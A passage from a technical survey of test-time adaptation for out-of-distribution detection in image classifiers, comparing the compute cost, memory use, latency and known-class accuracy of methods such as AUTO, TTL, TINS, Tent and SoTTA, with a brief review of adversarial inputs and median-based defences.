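A frozen layer doesn't need the gradient for its weights, which halves its share of the backward pass. Layers before the first trainable one need neither gradient, so backpropagation can stop before it reaches them. For a network of four equal blocks that each cost one unit in the forward pass, the approximate costs are:

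| Trainable part | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| All four blocks | 4 | 8 |
| Last block only | 4 | 2 |
| First block only | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt at the input, all blocks frozen | 4 | 4 |

A prompt may consist of only a few hundred numbers, but it is at the opposite end of the network from the loss, so the gradient must pass through every frozen layer to reach it. In TTL and TINS, it must pass through all of CLIP's text encoder. Batch normalization parameters are also few, but they are spread throughout the network, so training them takes about as much time and memory as training a prompt.

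### What an update keeps in memory

The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the layer's input in the forward pass. Without an update, the network can discard that input once later layers no longer need it. With an update, it has to keep such intermediate values, called activations, until the backward pass has used them. The memory they take grows with the number of images in the batch.

Later layers often need less memory because they work at lower resolution. In a typical ResNet-34 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the convolutional layers produce about 967,000 numbers per image, and the last block produces about 49,000 of these. At 4 bytes per number, storing the numbers for one suspected outlier and AUTO's 100 memory images takes about 390 MB for the whole network and 20 MB for the last block. Other layers add to both figures.

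The number of trainable weights is a poor guide to memory use. Computing gradients for the few weights in batch normalization layers requires storing activations from all over the network. When only a prompt is trained, the inputs to the frozen weight matrices don't have to be stored, but values for the attention layers and activation functions between them still do. TINS trains only the vector for one invented word in each phrase, yet Yang, Feng and colleagues measured a peak of 2,076 MB of extra memory for it.

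Ye and colleagues list much smaller figures, 4 MB for TTL and 0.25 MB for AdaND. These match the size of the vectors that each method keeps between inputs. TTL's bank holds 2,048 text vectors of 512 numbers, which take 4 MB at 4 bytes per number, and AdaND's queue of 128 image vectors takes 0.25 MB. An update also needs memory for activations, so TTL doesn't necessarily need 500 times less memory than TINS.

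### Average and worst-case latency in AUTO

Let t be the time for a plain forward pass, q the share of inputs that trigger an update, s the number of gradient steps per update and u the time per step. Then

mean time per input = t + q · s · u

time for an input that triggers an update = t + s · u

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AUTO*, report the mean. They ran a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with one image at a time on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics processor (GPU), where an image took about 5 milliseconds (ms) without updates. The time depended on which weights AUTO trained:

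| Weights that AUTO updates | Mean time per input |
|---|---|
| None | 1x |
| Final layer | 1.5x |
| First feature block | 1.8x |
| Second feature block | 2.3x |
| Third feature block | 2.9x |
| Batch normalization layers | 3.1x |
| Last feature block (AUTO's choice) | 3.4x |
| All weights | 11.2x |

At 3.4 times the 5 ms an input takes without updates, the mean is 17 ms, so updates add an average of 12 ms per input. AUTO doesn't report how many inputs triggered an update, but about half the images in its main tests were outliers. If half the inputs triggered an update, each update took 24 ms, and each of those inputs took 29 ms in total. If only one input in ten did, each of those inputs took 125 ms.

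An operator who plans for the mean can therefore end up with a backlog. Suppose a camera delivers a picture every 20 ms and AUTO takes 17 ms on average. If 100 outliers arrive in a row, at 29 ms each, the backlog grows by 9 ms per picture and reaches 0.9 seconds, so the detector falls behind just when there are many inputs to reject. Clearing the backlog takes 60 pictures in a row that need no update.

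Operators have some control over the delay because they can choose the number of update steps. On textures, as on Places365, most of the benefit comes from the first step. FPR95 was 22.5% with one step, 19.1% with two and 19.2% with five. If half the inputs trigger updates and each step takes 12 ms, one step would give a mean of 11 ms and a worst case of 17 ms, while five would give a mean of 35 ms and a worst case of 65 ms. Yang and colleagues recommend two steps, but one might be better when the deadline is tight.

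### Why operation counts don't match AUTO's timings

Training the last block took longer than training the first, with measured times of 3.4x and 1.8x respectively. Based on operation counts, the first block should take longer, because the gradient has to travel back through the entire network.

How often updates were triggered probably explains part of this. Training the first block barely improved detection, so many outliers may have kept scores above the margin and triggered no update. Training the last block pushed their scores down, which would trigger more updates. The work of changing the weights may also matter, since the last block of a ResNet-34 holds about 60% of the network's weights and the first only about 1%.

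The trigger rate could also explain why training all weights is so slow. Training the four blocks and the final layer separately adds times that sum to 6.9 forward passes, but training all weights together adds 10.2. Training all weights also made the network worse at classifying known classes. If it also lowered the network's confidence on ID images, more of them would have fallen below the margin and triggered updates.

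AUTO's memory leads to a larger mismatch in the opposite direction. Each step processes 100 stored images, so two steps require more than 200 forward passes, plus backward passes, yet an update seems to take only about as long as five forward passes.

This is probably because a single small image leaves most of the GPU idle. Much of the 5 ms would then go into starting each layer's computation, and a batch of 101 images would take little longer than one. If so, the 3.4x depends on the GPU's spare capacity, and a small processor without it could take far longer.

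### The cost of training prompts

Ye and colleagues timed CLIP-based detectors on one RTX 3090, with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset:

| Detector | Mean time per image | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM (no updates) | 8.18 ms | 42.77% |
| OODD (stored features, no gradients) | 8.23 ms | 23.64% |
| AdaND | 10.72 ms | 24.50% |
| TTL | 11.40 ms | 12.46% |
| TTL, updates stopped after 1,280 images | 8.36 ms | 14.21% |

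TTL's mean is 39% higher than MCM's. They attribute its extra computation over the other adaptive methods to where the prompts are. The others typically work on the encoders' outputs, while TTL trains prompts at the text encoder's input. With 1,000 classes, each update encodes 1,000 OOD prompts, backpropagates through the encoder for all of them and then encodes the new versions. By operation count, that is roughly 3,000 text-encoder passes for every 64 images.

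The delay is again uneven across images. Continuing the updates adds an average of about 3 ms per image compared with stopping them early. TTL updates once every 64 images, so a single update takes roughly 200 ms. The published algorithm updates the prompts before it computes the final score for the 64th image, so the update delays that score, while the other 63 images take little more than 8 ms each.

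With a larger batch, more images would share each update, but a stream of a given length would have fewer updates. Ye and colleagues note that very large batches make TTL learn new kinds of outliers too slowly.

Freezing TTL's prompts after 1,280 images, when it has made only 20 updates, removes nearly all the extra time but raises FPR95 by 1.75 points. The later updates help little on this benchmark, presumably because each stream contains only one OOD set. An operator who stops the updates would need some way to notice when a new kind of outlier arrives.

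AdaND takes 2.54 ms longer per image than MCM, which is surprisingly long for a method that trains only a single linear layer with two outputs. For every eight inputs, it also runs one noise image through the image encoder, which could account for about 1 ms of the difference. Some of the added time in a method that uses backpropagation may therefore come from outside the backward pass.

Training before deployment can avoid the delay. FA, the detector with prompts trained on ID data, takes two hours to train and then 8.20 ms per image. Its FPR95 is 25.75%, about the same as AdaND's but much worse than TTL's.

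### TINS: many steps in sequence

Yang, Feng and colleagues measured the speed of TINS on an RTX 4090 with different numbers of gradient steps per phrase. Going from 0 to 40 steps lowered FPR95 from 21.80% to 6.66%, but it also reduced the speed from 263 images a second to 105, raising the time per image from 3.8 ms to 9.5 ms.

TINS probably needs fewer text-encoder passes per image than TTL, because it trains one phrase for each suspected outlier, while TTL trains 1,000 at a time. Training a phrase for 40 steps takes 40 forward and 40 backward passes. If one image in six is a suspected outlier, that averages about 13 passes per image, compared with about 47 for TTL. But TINS's updates add more time, 5.7 ms per image on a newer GPU compared with TTL's 3 ms, possibly in part because the steps for a phrase must run one after another, while a GPU can process TTL's prompts in parallel.

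Throughput is also a poor measure of how long a particular image waits. With TINS's default batch of 256 images, a system that processes 105 images a second needs 2.4 seconds per batch. If it returns results only after finishing the batch, every image waits at least that long.

The operator also has to wait for each batch to fill. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second needs about 10 seconds to collect 256 pictures, and 8 seconds to collect the 200 in each batch that Gao and colleagues used to test UniEnt. AUTO avoids this wait because it handles one picture at a time.

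We cannot tell from the timings for AUTO, TTL and TINS which method is fastest, because the backbones, GPUs and image sizes differ. The ratios also have different baselines, and the same added delay gives a larger ratio when the baseline is faster. AUTO's 3.4x is relative to 5 ms for a small network on tiny images, while TTL's 1.4x is relative to 8.18 ms for a much larger network.

### Using gradients without changing weights

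ODIN and GradNorm, the gradient-based scores from the introduction, leave the weights unchanged. ODIN uses two forward passes and one backward pass. Because all layers are frozen, the backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, so ODIN takes about as long as three forward passes. On a network that takes 5 ms per image, ODIN should take about 15 ms, slightly less than AUTO's mean of 17 ms.

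ODIN adds the same delay to every image, so the delay is easier to plan for. But its extra computation improves detection much less than AUTO's does. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ODIN's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 82.8%, compared with 11.9% for AUTO. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the figures were 50.8% and 13.5%.

GradNorm can be cheaper still. The size of its gradient for the final layer's weights, measured as the sum of absolute values, is

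(Σ_j |z_j|) · (Σ_i |p_i − 1/K|)

where z_j are the features that enter the layer and p_i are the class probabilities. Both come from the forward pass, so this version of the score needs no backward pass at all.

### When the stream doesn't wait

In most published tests, the next batch arrives only after the method has finished with the last one, so a slow method processes as many images as a fast one. Alfarra and colleagues objected to this in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation under Computational Time Constraints* (2024), and Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo built on their work in *Tempora* (2026). Both groups studied adaptation to covariate shift.

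As Sreeram and colleagues describe it, the main protocol by Alfarra and colleagues delivers batches at the speed of the unadapted network. If a method needs δ ms for a batch and batches arrive every γ ms, the next

⌈δ/γ⌉ − 1

batches get no adaptation, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With γ at 40 ms and δ at 75 ms, the method misses every other batch. A second copy of the model answers the missed batches, so every image still gets a prediction, but the method has fewer images to learn from. Under this rule, simple, fast methods did better than slower and more sophisticated ones.

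Sreeram and colleagues criticize this protocol on several grounds. It lets the second copy of the model run without penalty, although many devices could not run two models at once. Rounding makes the penalty rise in steps, so with γ at 100 ms, a method that takes 101 ms misses as many batches as one that takes 200 ms. A method that finishes just after a batch arrives must wait for the next one, although it could have started on the batch already there. The pace of the stream also depends on the speed of the model, whereas a real camera's frame rate does not.

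Their own protocol has only one model, which takes the latest batch as soon as it is free. Earlier batches that it has not reached get no answer and count as wrong, so the result is

share of batches answered × accuracy on those batches

They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with batches of 64 images on an RTX 4080. The methods included Tent, ETA (EATA without its penalty on weight changes) and two more recent methods, CMF and SAR. AdaBN, which only recomputes the normalization statistics, uses no gradients. When batches arrived about as fast as the unadapted network could process them, the results were:

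| Method | Time per batch | Batches answered | Accuracy on answered batches | Accuracy on all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Tent more than doubled accuracy on the images it classified but did worse overall than no adaptation. It classified 41.2% of the batches, so it would have needed an accuracy above 44% on those to match the unadapted model. ETA updates only on selected images but was no faster than Tent, probably because the whole batch still goes through the backward pass.

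This is the strictest setting, and the penalty disappears when the stream is slow enough. With 113 ms between batches, Tent and ETA would miss hardly any batches. Sreeram and colleagues estimate that a GPU at full capacity could serve about 53 video cameras with the unadapted network, but only about 13 if the operator reserved enough time for even CMF's updates.

Sreeram and colleagues ran more than 750 timed comparisons on various networks, datasets and devices, and time limits changed the rankings in all these settings. The ResNet-50 tests on ImageNet-C made up 240 of the comparisons, with 16 sets of time limits for each of 15 corruptions. Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the corruptions, but it came first in only 29 of these 240 timed comparisons and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA never came first without time limits, but it did in 103 of the timed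 comparisons. The comparisons used the methods' default settings and a single random seed, so close rankings might change with tuning, but tuning accuracy could not make up for a method producing predictions for only a fifth of the batches.

### Late answers and limited budgets

A late answer is not always useless. For an interactive application, Sreeram and colleagues multiply accuracy by

1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

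where λ is the normal response time of 39.9 ms, d is the extra wait and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value. A user who submits a new batch as soon as the last answer appears waits 56 ms for Tent to finish its previous update and 41 ms for the new answer. That is 57 ms more than normal.

With T at 50 ms, the factor is 0.15, which reduces Tent's accuracy of 42.9% to a score of 6.5%. With T at one second, the factor is 0.94 and the score is about 40%, well above AdaBN's 31.7%. Even at one second, ETA scores slightly higher than CMF, although CMF is more accurate.

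A third test limits the total time for updates, as a drone's battery might. Once updates have added one second in total, the method must stop updating and continue with its current weights and stored statistics. Tent could adapt on only about 18 of 781 batches, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.1%, which is chance with 1,000 classes. Five of the six gradient-based methods collapsed in this way. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalization statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT-IM, which keeps the statistics from training, had an accuracy of 32.2%.

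By contrast, TTL's FPR95 rises by less than two points when it stops after 20 updates. TTL never changes the image encoder or its statistics, so the classifier still works once the detector is frozen. Whether an operator can safely stop updating therefore depends on what the method has changed, and this needs to be tested before deployment.

### What missed updates would mean for OOD detection

Neither study measures OOD detection. Both report classification accuracy on images from known classes. The same protocols could easily be used to test OOD detection, but a missed batch would have different consequences. If a second model handles the missed inputs, the share of outliers accepted among them depends on how well that model detects outliers.

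AUTO's figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose images arrive every 5 ms, the fastest pace that the frozen ResNet-34 can handle. At a mean of 17 ms, AUTO would process about 29% of them, and a frozen copy of the network would answer the rest. With the energy score, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 11.85% for AUTO and 82.65% for the frozen network. If each used a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the combined system would accept

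0.29 · 11.85% + 0.71 · 82.65% ≈ 62%

of the outliers. The real figure would probably be higher, since AUTO would also learn from fewer outliers. An operator could reduce the loss by regularly copying AUTO's new weights to the second network, but its threshold might then need to change as well.

The added latency matters little if pictures arrive more slowly than the model can process them and update. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second leaves 40 ms for each, and AUTO needs an estimated 29 ms. The same GPU could serve eight such cameras with the frozen network but only two with AUTO, and bursts of outliers would still cause delays.

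The *Tempora* timings also suggest that AUTO would be much slower on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 takes about 0.6 ms per image in batches of 64, so one pass over AUTO's 1,000 stored images, one per class, would take about 0.6 seconds. If each step uses the entire memory, as in the pseudocode, the forward passes for one suspected outlier would take 1.2 seconds. AUTO freezes all but the last block, so it could save computation by storing the earlier blocks' outputs, if they don't depend on the other images in the batch.

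### Answering before updating

AUTO scores each input before learning from it, so a system can send the answer first and update afterwards. Tent and the other gradient-based methods in *Tempora* also do most of their extra work after the answer, adding only about 1 ms before it and 56 to 154 ms after it. The current input therefore gets its answer almost as quickly as without updates, and any delay falls on the next one.

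This works well when there are gaps between inputs. A system that inspects one product every second can easily finish a 24 ms update before the next product arrives. In a continuous stream, it only shifts the delay to the user whose input follows the outlier. A system could also postpone updates until it is idle or skip some when a queue forms, but it would then adapt more slowly to new outliers.

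Some methods need to update before they answer. DOCO runs presumed outliers through the network again after training its prompt, and TINS recomputes an image's score after adding the new phrase. But TINS trains a phrase only when the score is below 0.3, so if the rejection threshold is higher than that, it may be able to reject the image immediately. The phrase would still help with later images.

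Updating a second copy of the model in the background lets the main copy keep processing inputs. The update can still slow the main copy if both run on the same processor, and the second copy needs memory for its own weights and activations. This is realistic in a data center but less so on a camera or drone.

AUTO, TTL and TINS were all timed on desktop GPUs, so their timings are a poor guide to speed on small devices. Sreeram and colleagues ran their adaptation methods on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with 16 GB of memory. The methods that performed best there differed from those that performed best on the GPU, which they attribute to gradient-based methods being less well optimized for ordinary processors. AUTO could slow down more than most methods, because each of its steps processes every image stored in its memory. Memory may be the first obstacle for TINS, which needs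 an extra 2 GB, more than many small devices have available.

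## How updates lower accuracy on the known classes

A road camera's network that was trained to recognize buses but not trams can lose accuracy on buses in three ways. If a tram is correctly flagged as out-of-distribution, the resulting weight update can still lower accuracy on buses, because the network recognizes them partly by features that trams share. If a bus is flagged by mistake, the update trains the network to give buses lower confidence. If a tram is misclassified as a bus, the detector may store the picture as an example of a bus and train on it later.

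### Features that trams and buses share

Take a small network with two classes, bus and truck, and two features, one for a row of windows and one for tires. Its final layer computes

bus logit = 2 · windows + 1 · tires

truck logit = 0 · windows + 2 · tires

A bus has both features, windows and tires, each with a value of 1, so its logits are 3 for "bus" and 2 for "truck", and the network classifies it correctly. A truck has only tires, so its logits are 1 and 2, and the network classifies it correctly too. A tram has windows but no tires, so its logits are 2 and 0, and the network gives "bus" a probability of 88%.

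AUTO's outlier loss pushes the tram's two probabilities towards 50%. The tram has no tires, so the gradient changes only the weights for windows. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes these weights from 2 for bus and 0 for truck to 1.62 and 0.38, and the second changes them to 1.34 and 0.66. The bus now has logits of 2.34 for bus and 2.66 for truck, so the network classifies it as a truck, although neither update used a picture of a bus.

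Training on a stored bus at the same time would help, but the final layer alone can't give the tram equal probabilities and still separate buses from trucks. Equal probabilities require windows to have the same weight in both logits. The layer then can't use windows to tell a bus from a truck, and it can't use tires because both have them. Earlier layers have to supply another feature, such as rails. This fits AUTO's results, in which training the final layer barely improved detection, while training the last block of feature layers improved it greatly.

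Yang and colleagues tested different combinations of AUTO's losses, using a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The consistency loss applies when the updated network and its frozen copy predict different classes.

| Losses in use | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no updates) | 77.51% | 83.53% |
| ID memory | 77.50% | 79.89% |
| Outlier loss | 65.92% | 60.26% |
| Outlier loss and ID memory | 77.55% | 12.54% |
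| Outlier loss, ID memory and consistency loss | 77.90% | 11.85% |

The outlier loss alone lowers average accuracy over the stream by 11.6 points. The network was probably less accurate than this average by the end of the stream, because the average includes images it classified before most of the decline. If accuracy fell steadily from 77.5%, it would have ended near 54%.

Adding the ID memory restores accuracy and cuts FPR95 from 60% to 13%. A likely reason is that without the memory, the network is trained only to make uncertain predictions, which lowers the scores of ID images as well as outliers.

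The consistency loss adds only 0.35 points of accuracy, which may be chance. In another table, the full method's accuracy is 77.16% with the softmax score and 77.90% with the energy score. The score shouldn't affect the predicted class unless it also affects which inputs trigger updates, so differences of this size are hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how much of the 11.6-point loss comes from shared features, because AUTO's filter must have flagged some ID images too. Training on outliers before deployment gives cleaner evidence, since engineers choose the outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure significantly lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the known classes, by more than 10% on inputs with a covariate shift. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) supports this with a theorem showing that, for detectors that use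 the maximum softmax probability, training for uniform predictions on outliers conflicts with accuracy on shifted inputs from known classes. For instance, training a network to give uniform predictions on trams could also lower its confidence on a bus in fog.

Some methods lower accuracy on unshifted images more than others. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.51% to 76.84%, while POEM, another method that trains on outliers, lowered it to 69.49%.

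How well AUTO preserves ID accuracy also depends on which weights it updates. When Yang and colleagues updated all the weights, ID accuracy fell to 64.57%, compared with 75.38% when they updated only the third block and 77.32% when they updated only the batch normalization layers. The memory holds one image for each of the 100 classes, which is apparently too few to keep the whole network stable.

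### What AUTO still loses

The full method preserves accuracy on some networks but not on others:

| Network and ID dataset | Without updates | With AUTO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.87% | 94.98% | +0.11 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.53% | 93.33% | −1.20 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 77.51% | 77.90% | +0.39 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.84% | 73.71% | −2.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.12% | 73.38% | −2.74 |
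| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 78.01% | 79.45% | +1.44 |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the paper's text gives a loss of 1.13 points, but the figures in its table differ by 2.13.

Yang and colleagues call these losses acceptable and say they will not affect safe deployment. That depends on how common outliers are. With the ResNet-50, a loss of 2.74 points means that about 1,370 more of the 50,000 ID images are misclassified. AUTO's FPR95 was 44 points lower than that of the energy score without updates, so it rejects about 4,400 more of every 10,000 outliers. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and these rates hold for other mixes, the updates do more harm than good when fewer than about 6% of inputs are outliers. This threshold is rough, because AUTO would make fewer updates on such a stream, which would probably reduce both the harm and the benefit.

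An operator could avoid the loss in accuracy by using two networks. AUTO already keeps a frozen copy of the original network, which could classify each image while the updated network only accepts or rejects it. ID accuracy would then stay at 76.12%, but this would require extra forward passes. This approach would not suit Tent or UniEnt, because their updates are meant to improve classification.

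Accuracy may fall more when outliers resemble known classes. On Places365, where AUTO's detection was weakest, adding AUTO lowered ID accuracy from 76.84% to 75.67% for a network trained with Outlier Exposure and from 77.75% to 75.23% for one trained with WOODS. For the ordinary ResNet-34, the paper gives an accuracy of 76.24% in one table and 77.53% in another, so it isn't clear whether that network's accuracy fell.

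### Known classes mistaken for outliers

Zhao and colleagues measured how often simple scores correctly classified corrupted images as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). They tried every possible threshold and kept the best one. Choosing it requires labels that a deployed system doesn't have.

| ID dataset | Correct with best entropy threshold | Correct with best energy threshold |
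|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 75.98% | 75.43% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 70.15% | 68.79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 59.90% | 60.54% |
| ImageNet-C | 67.08% | 65.42% |

A split with two bell curves, like UniEnt's, does about as well as the best thresholds on the first three datasets but gets only 55.42% right on ImageNet-C. Guessing would get 50% right in an equal mix. The ImageNet-C figures are all multiples of 1/240, so that test may have used only 240 images.

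If the network flags an image of a bus in fog as out-of-distribution, the outlier loss makes its prediction for that image more uniform. Suppose the predicted probabilities are 60% for "bus", 30% for "truck" and 10% for "car". One step on the logits at a learning rate of 1 changes them to 51%, 35% and 14%, so "bus" is still the top class. But the network can only make this change by updating weights that it also uses for other images of buses. After the update, it may misclassify a bus in thicker fog, for which "bus" had a smaller lead over "truck".

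Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that AUROC rose and ID accuracy fell as they gradually increased the weight of UniEnt's entropy maximization. With ROSETTA's losses for angles and feature lengths, accuracy held steady as they increased the weight.

As the introduction's toy detector showed, such mistakes make up more of the flagged inputs when outliers are rare. The OOD share also affects the inputs that pass. Suppose a filter flags 5% of ID inputs and 70% of OOD inputs. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are outliers, it flags 45 ID inputs and 70 outliers, so 39% of the flagged inputs are ID. The same calculation for other shares gives:

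| OOD share of the stream | ID share of flagged inputs | OOD share of unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 39% | 3% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.3% |

When half the inputs are outliers, nearly a quarter of the inputs that pass as ID are outliers. If outliers are rare, almost all the inputs that pass are ID, but the outlier loss is also applied mostly to ID images. AUTO reduces both problems by not updating on inputs between its two margins, which leaves it fewer inputs to learn from.

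Real detectors can do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that store suspected outliers instead of changing weights. In streams where 1% of inputs were outliers and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were ID within a few batches. Detection got worse in all 96 combinations of data and model. These detectors store the most OOD-looking inputs from each batch, so a batch without outliers always adds ID inputs. Other ID inputs that resemble the stored ones then look more like outliers, so the detector stores more of them.

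Balachandran describes this feedback with a simple model. If a share ρ of the stored inputs is wrong, the next one is wrong with probability a + bρ. For b below 1, ρ settles at

ρ = a/(1 − b)

When a is 4.5%, the share of wrong entries settles at 9% if b is 0.5 and at 90% if b is 0.95, which is about the value Balachandran measured. AUTO could have a similar feedback loop, because each update on a misjudged bus may push more buses below the outlier margin.

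When conditions change, the mistakes become systematic. When Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary CIFAR-100 images with corrupted ones, AUTO learned to reject the corrupted images as if they were outliers, with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 74.0% for the frozen network. In their stream of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and Places365 outliers, AUTO's ID accuracy was 19.9%, compared with 20.5% for the frozen network and 59.5% for Tent. AUTO's worst failure on this stream was the collapse of outlier detection described earlier, but it also left classification errors that adaptation could have corrected.

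### Outliers mistaken for known classes

AUTO's memory can store outliers as examples of known classes, and more outliers should produce more wrong entries. When half the images were OOD, ID accuracy was 77.16% with this memory and 78.27% with a fixed memory of class averages. With 10% outliers, the two were nearly equal, at 78.39% and 78.31%. These results are consistent with wrong entries lowering accuracy, but the 1.1-point gap is weak evidence because two versions of the full method differ by 0.7 points.

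Methods that minimize entropy can lose far more. Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SoTTA*, mixed the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of irrelevant images and measured accuracy on the CIFAR images alone. They used a ResNet-18 and batches of 64:

| Method | No irrelevant images | CIFAR-100 images | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
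| Batch statistics only | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 52.1% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 36.0% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

Random noise lowers accuracy the most, although it looks least like a CIFAR image. Most of Tent's loss in that stream seems to come from the batch statistics, since accuracy drops to 54.8% even without gradient steps. With CIFAR-100 images mixed in instead, the statistics remain useful, but the gradient steps, which add 2.6 points in a clean stream, lower accuracy by 2.3 points.

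EATA loses more accuracy than Tent in all three of these mixed streams, even though it has a confidence filter. Such a filter can therefore fail badly when the network is confident about the wrong images.

Gong and colleagues also tracked the gradients from the noise images as the network adapted with ordinary entropy minimization. These gradients shrank quickly, which means the network was learning to make confident predictions about noise. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the CIFAR images fell.

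Their remedy, SoTTA, changes both the choice of images and the loss. It keeps a memory of 64 images and admits only those above a confidence threshold, 99% for CIFAR-10-C. To balance the predicted classes, it replaces a random image from the class with the most entries when a new image arrives and the memory is full. The network tends to assign irrelevant images to only a few classes, so this balancing keeps them from filling the memory. SoTTA takes its normalization statistics from a moving average over the memory instead of the current batch.

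The new loss asks for predictions that stay confident when the weights change slightly. With E for entropy and θ for the trainable weights, SoTTA minimizes

max E(x; θ + ε) over all changes ε of length at most ρ

where ρ is now a small constant, 0.05 in the tests. Suppose one setting of the weights has an entropy of 0.15 that can jump to 0.90 after a small change, while another has 0.20 and never rises above 0.25. Ordinary entropy minimization prefers the first and SoTTA the second. The idea is that an irrelevant image with a large gradient will then do less damage to the network's other predictions.

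SoTTA approximates the worst change by taking a step of length ρ along the gradient. It computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights, so each update needs two forward and two backward passes.

The new loss seems to raise accuracy more than the memory does. The full method had an average accuracy of 81.9% over five kinds of stream, including one with malicious images. The new loss alone reached 75.4%, while the memory with ordinary entropy minimization reached 57.9%, about the same as no adaptation. With the confidence threshold but neither class balancing nor the new loss, accuracy was 34.9% even in the stream without irrelevant images, probably because the network was training on its own confident mistakes and predicting fewer and fewer classes.

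SoTTA loses accuracy with some outliers on larger datasets. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 39.8% in a clean stream and 39.0% with random noise, but only 27.9% with CIFAR-100 images.

SoTTA protects the classifier's accuracy, but it can detect outliers less well than an unadapted network. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted house numbers. SoTTA had the highest accuracy on the known classes, at 86.28%, but its AUROC for detecting outliers was 68.13%, compared with 77.89% for the unadapted network.

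They then chose the entropy threshold for each method that gave the best average of two figures, the share of ID images accepted with the right class and the share of outliers rejected:

| Method | ID accuracy before rejections | ID images accepted with the right class | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.26% | 70.19% | 59.79% |
| UniEnt | 84.65% | 65.22% | 89.54% |
| SoTTA | 86.15% | 72.98% | 43.97% |

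UniEnt rejects twice as many outliers as SoTTA, but it also rejects so many ID images that the share of ID images with a correct, accepted answer drops by 19 points. ID accuracy before rejections does not reveal this drop, because it is almost the same for all three methods.

Li and Shelhamer also replaced softmax, whose probabilities must add up to 1, with a separate probability for each class, so that all of them can be low at once. They fine-tuned the final layer on training data, then ran Tent with the new output. AUROC rose from 70.02% to 83.01%, and ID accuracy was 85.08%, almost the same as before. Softmax may therefore cause part of the damage that entropy minimization does to detection.

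Tent is more accurate in Li and Shelhamer's tests than in those by Gao and colleagues, where its ID accuracy was 79.38%. The two networks perform almost identically without updates, but Li and Shelhamer reset theirs after each type of corruption. This suggests that much of Tent's accuracy loss builds up over longer streams.

### Malicious inputs

The irrelevant images in most of these tests lower accuracy by accident, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a few malicious inputs in a batch can make an adapting network misclassify other users' ordinary inputs. Unlike in a fixed network, one user's input can affect the answers for others through the batch statistics and the weight updates.

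In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) proposed using the median instead of the mean for normalization, because an attacker can move the mean arbitrarily far with a single extreme value. If nine values are 1 and the tenth is 101, the mean is 11 and the median is still 1. Using the median made several adaptation methods more robust and lowered accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. They also tested the filters in SoTTA and in ETA, a simpler variant of EATA, and found that both let malicious inputs through. SoTTA's accuracy of 84.5% on its own test with malicious images therefore doesn't guarantee that it can withstand other attacks.

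The median could also help with ordinary outliers, but only while they are a minority. In the earlier example, where a channel averages 1 on ID images and 5 on outliers, a batch with 10% outliers has a mean of 1.4 and a median of about 1.1, but in an equal mix both are 3.

Su, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) that studies may overstate the practical risk of attack by assuming too powerful an attacker, such as one who can see other users' inputs. But they also report an effective attack under assumptions they consider realistic. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defense that operators can wrap around existing adaptation methods.

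This research concerns adaptation to covariate shift, mostly in batches. AUTO handles one input at a time, so an attacker has no batch statistics to distort. But its updates change the weights for all later users, so handling inputs singly doesn't alone remove the risk.

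## What happens when the stream keeps changing

A test-time update uses inputs that have just arrived, but the model applies the new weights to the next ones. If the stream changes in between, the update may not suit the new inputs. On a road camera, for example, the fog may lift, horses may replace trams, or a convoy of buses may pass.

Most tests of these detectors shuffle the images, so the mix of inputs doesn't shift over time. When Yang, Feng and colleagues shuffled the stream in three different ways, TINS had an FPR95 of 6.80%, give or take 0.09 points. The results varied far more when one kind of outlier followed another.

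### New kinds of outliers

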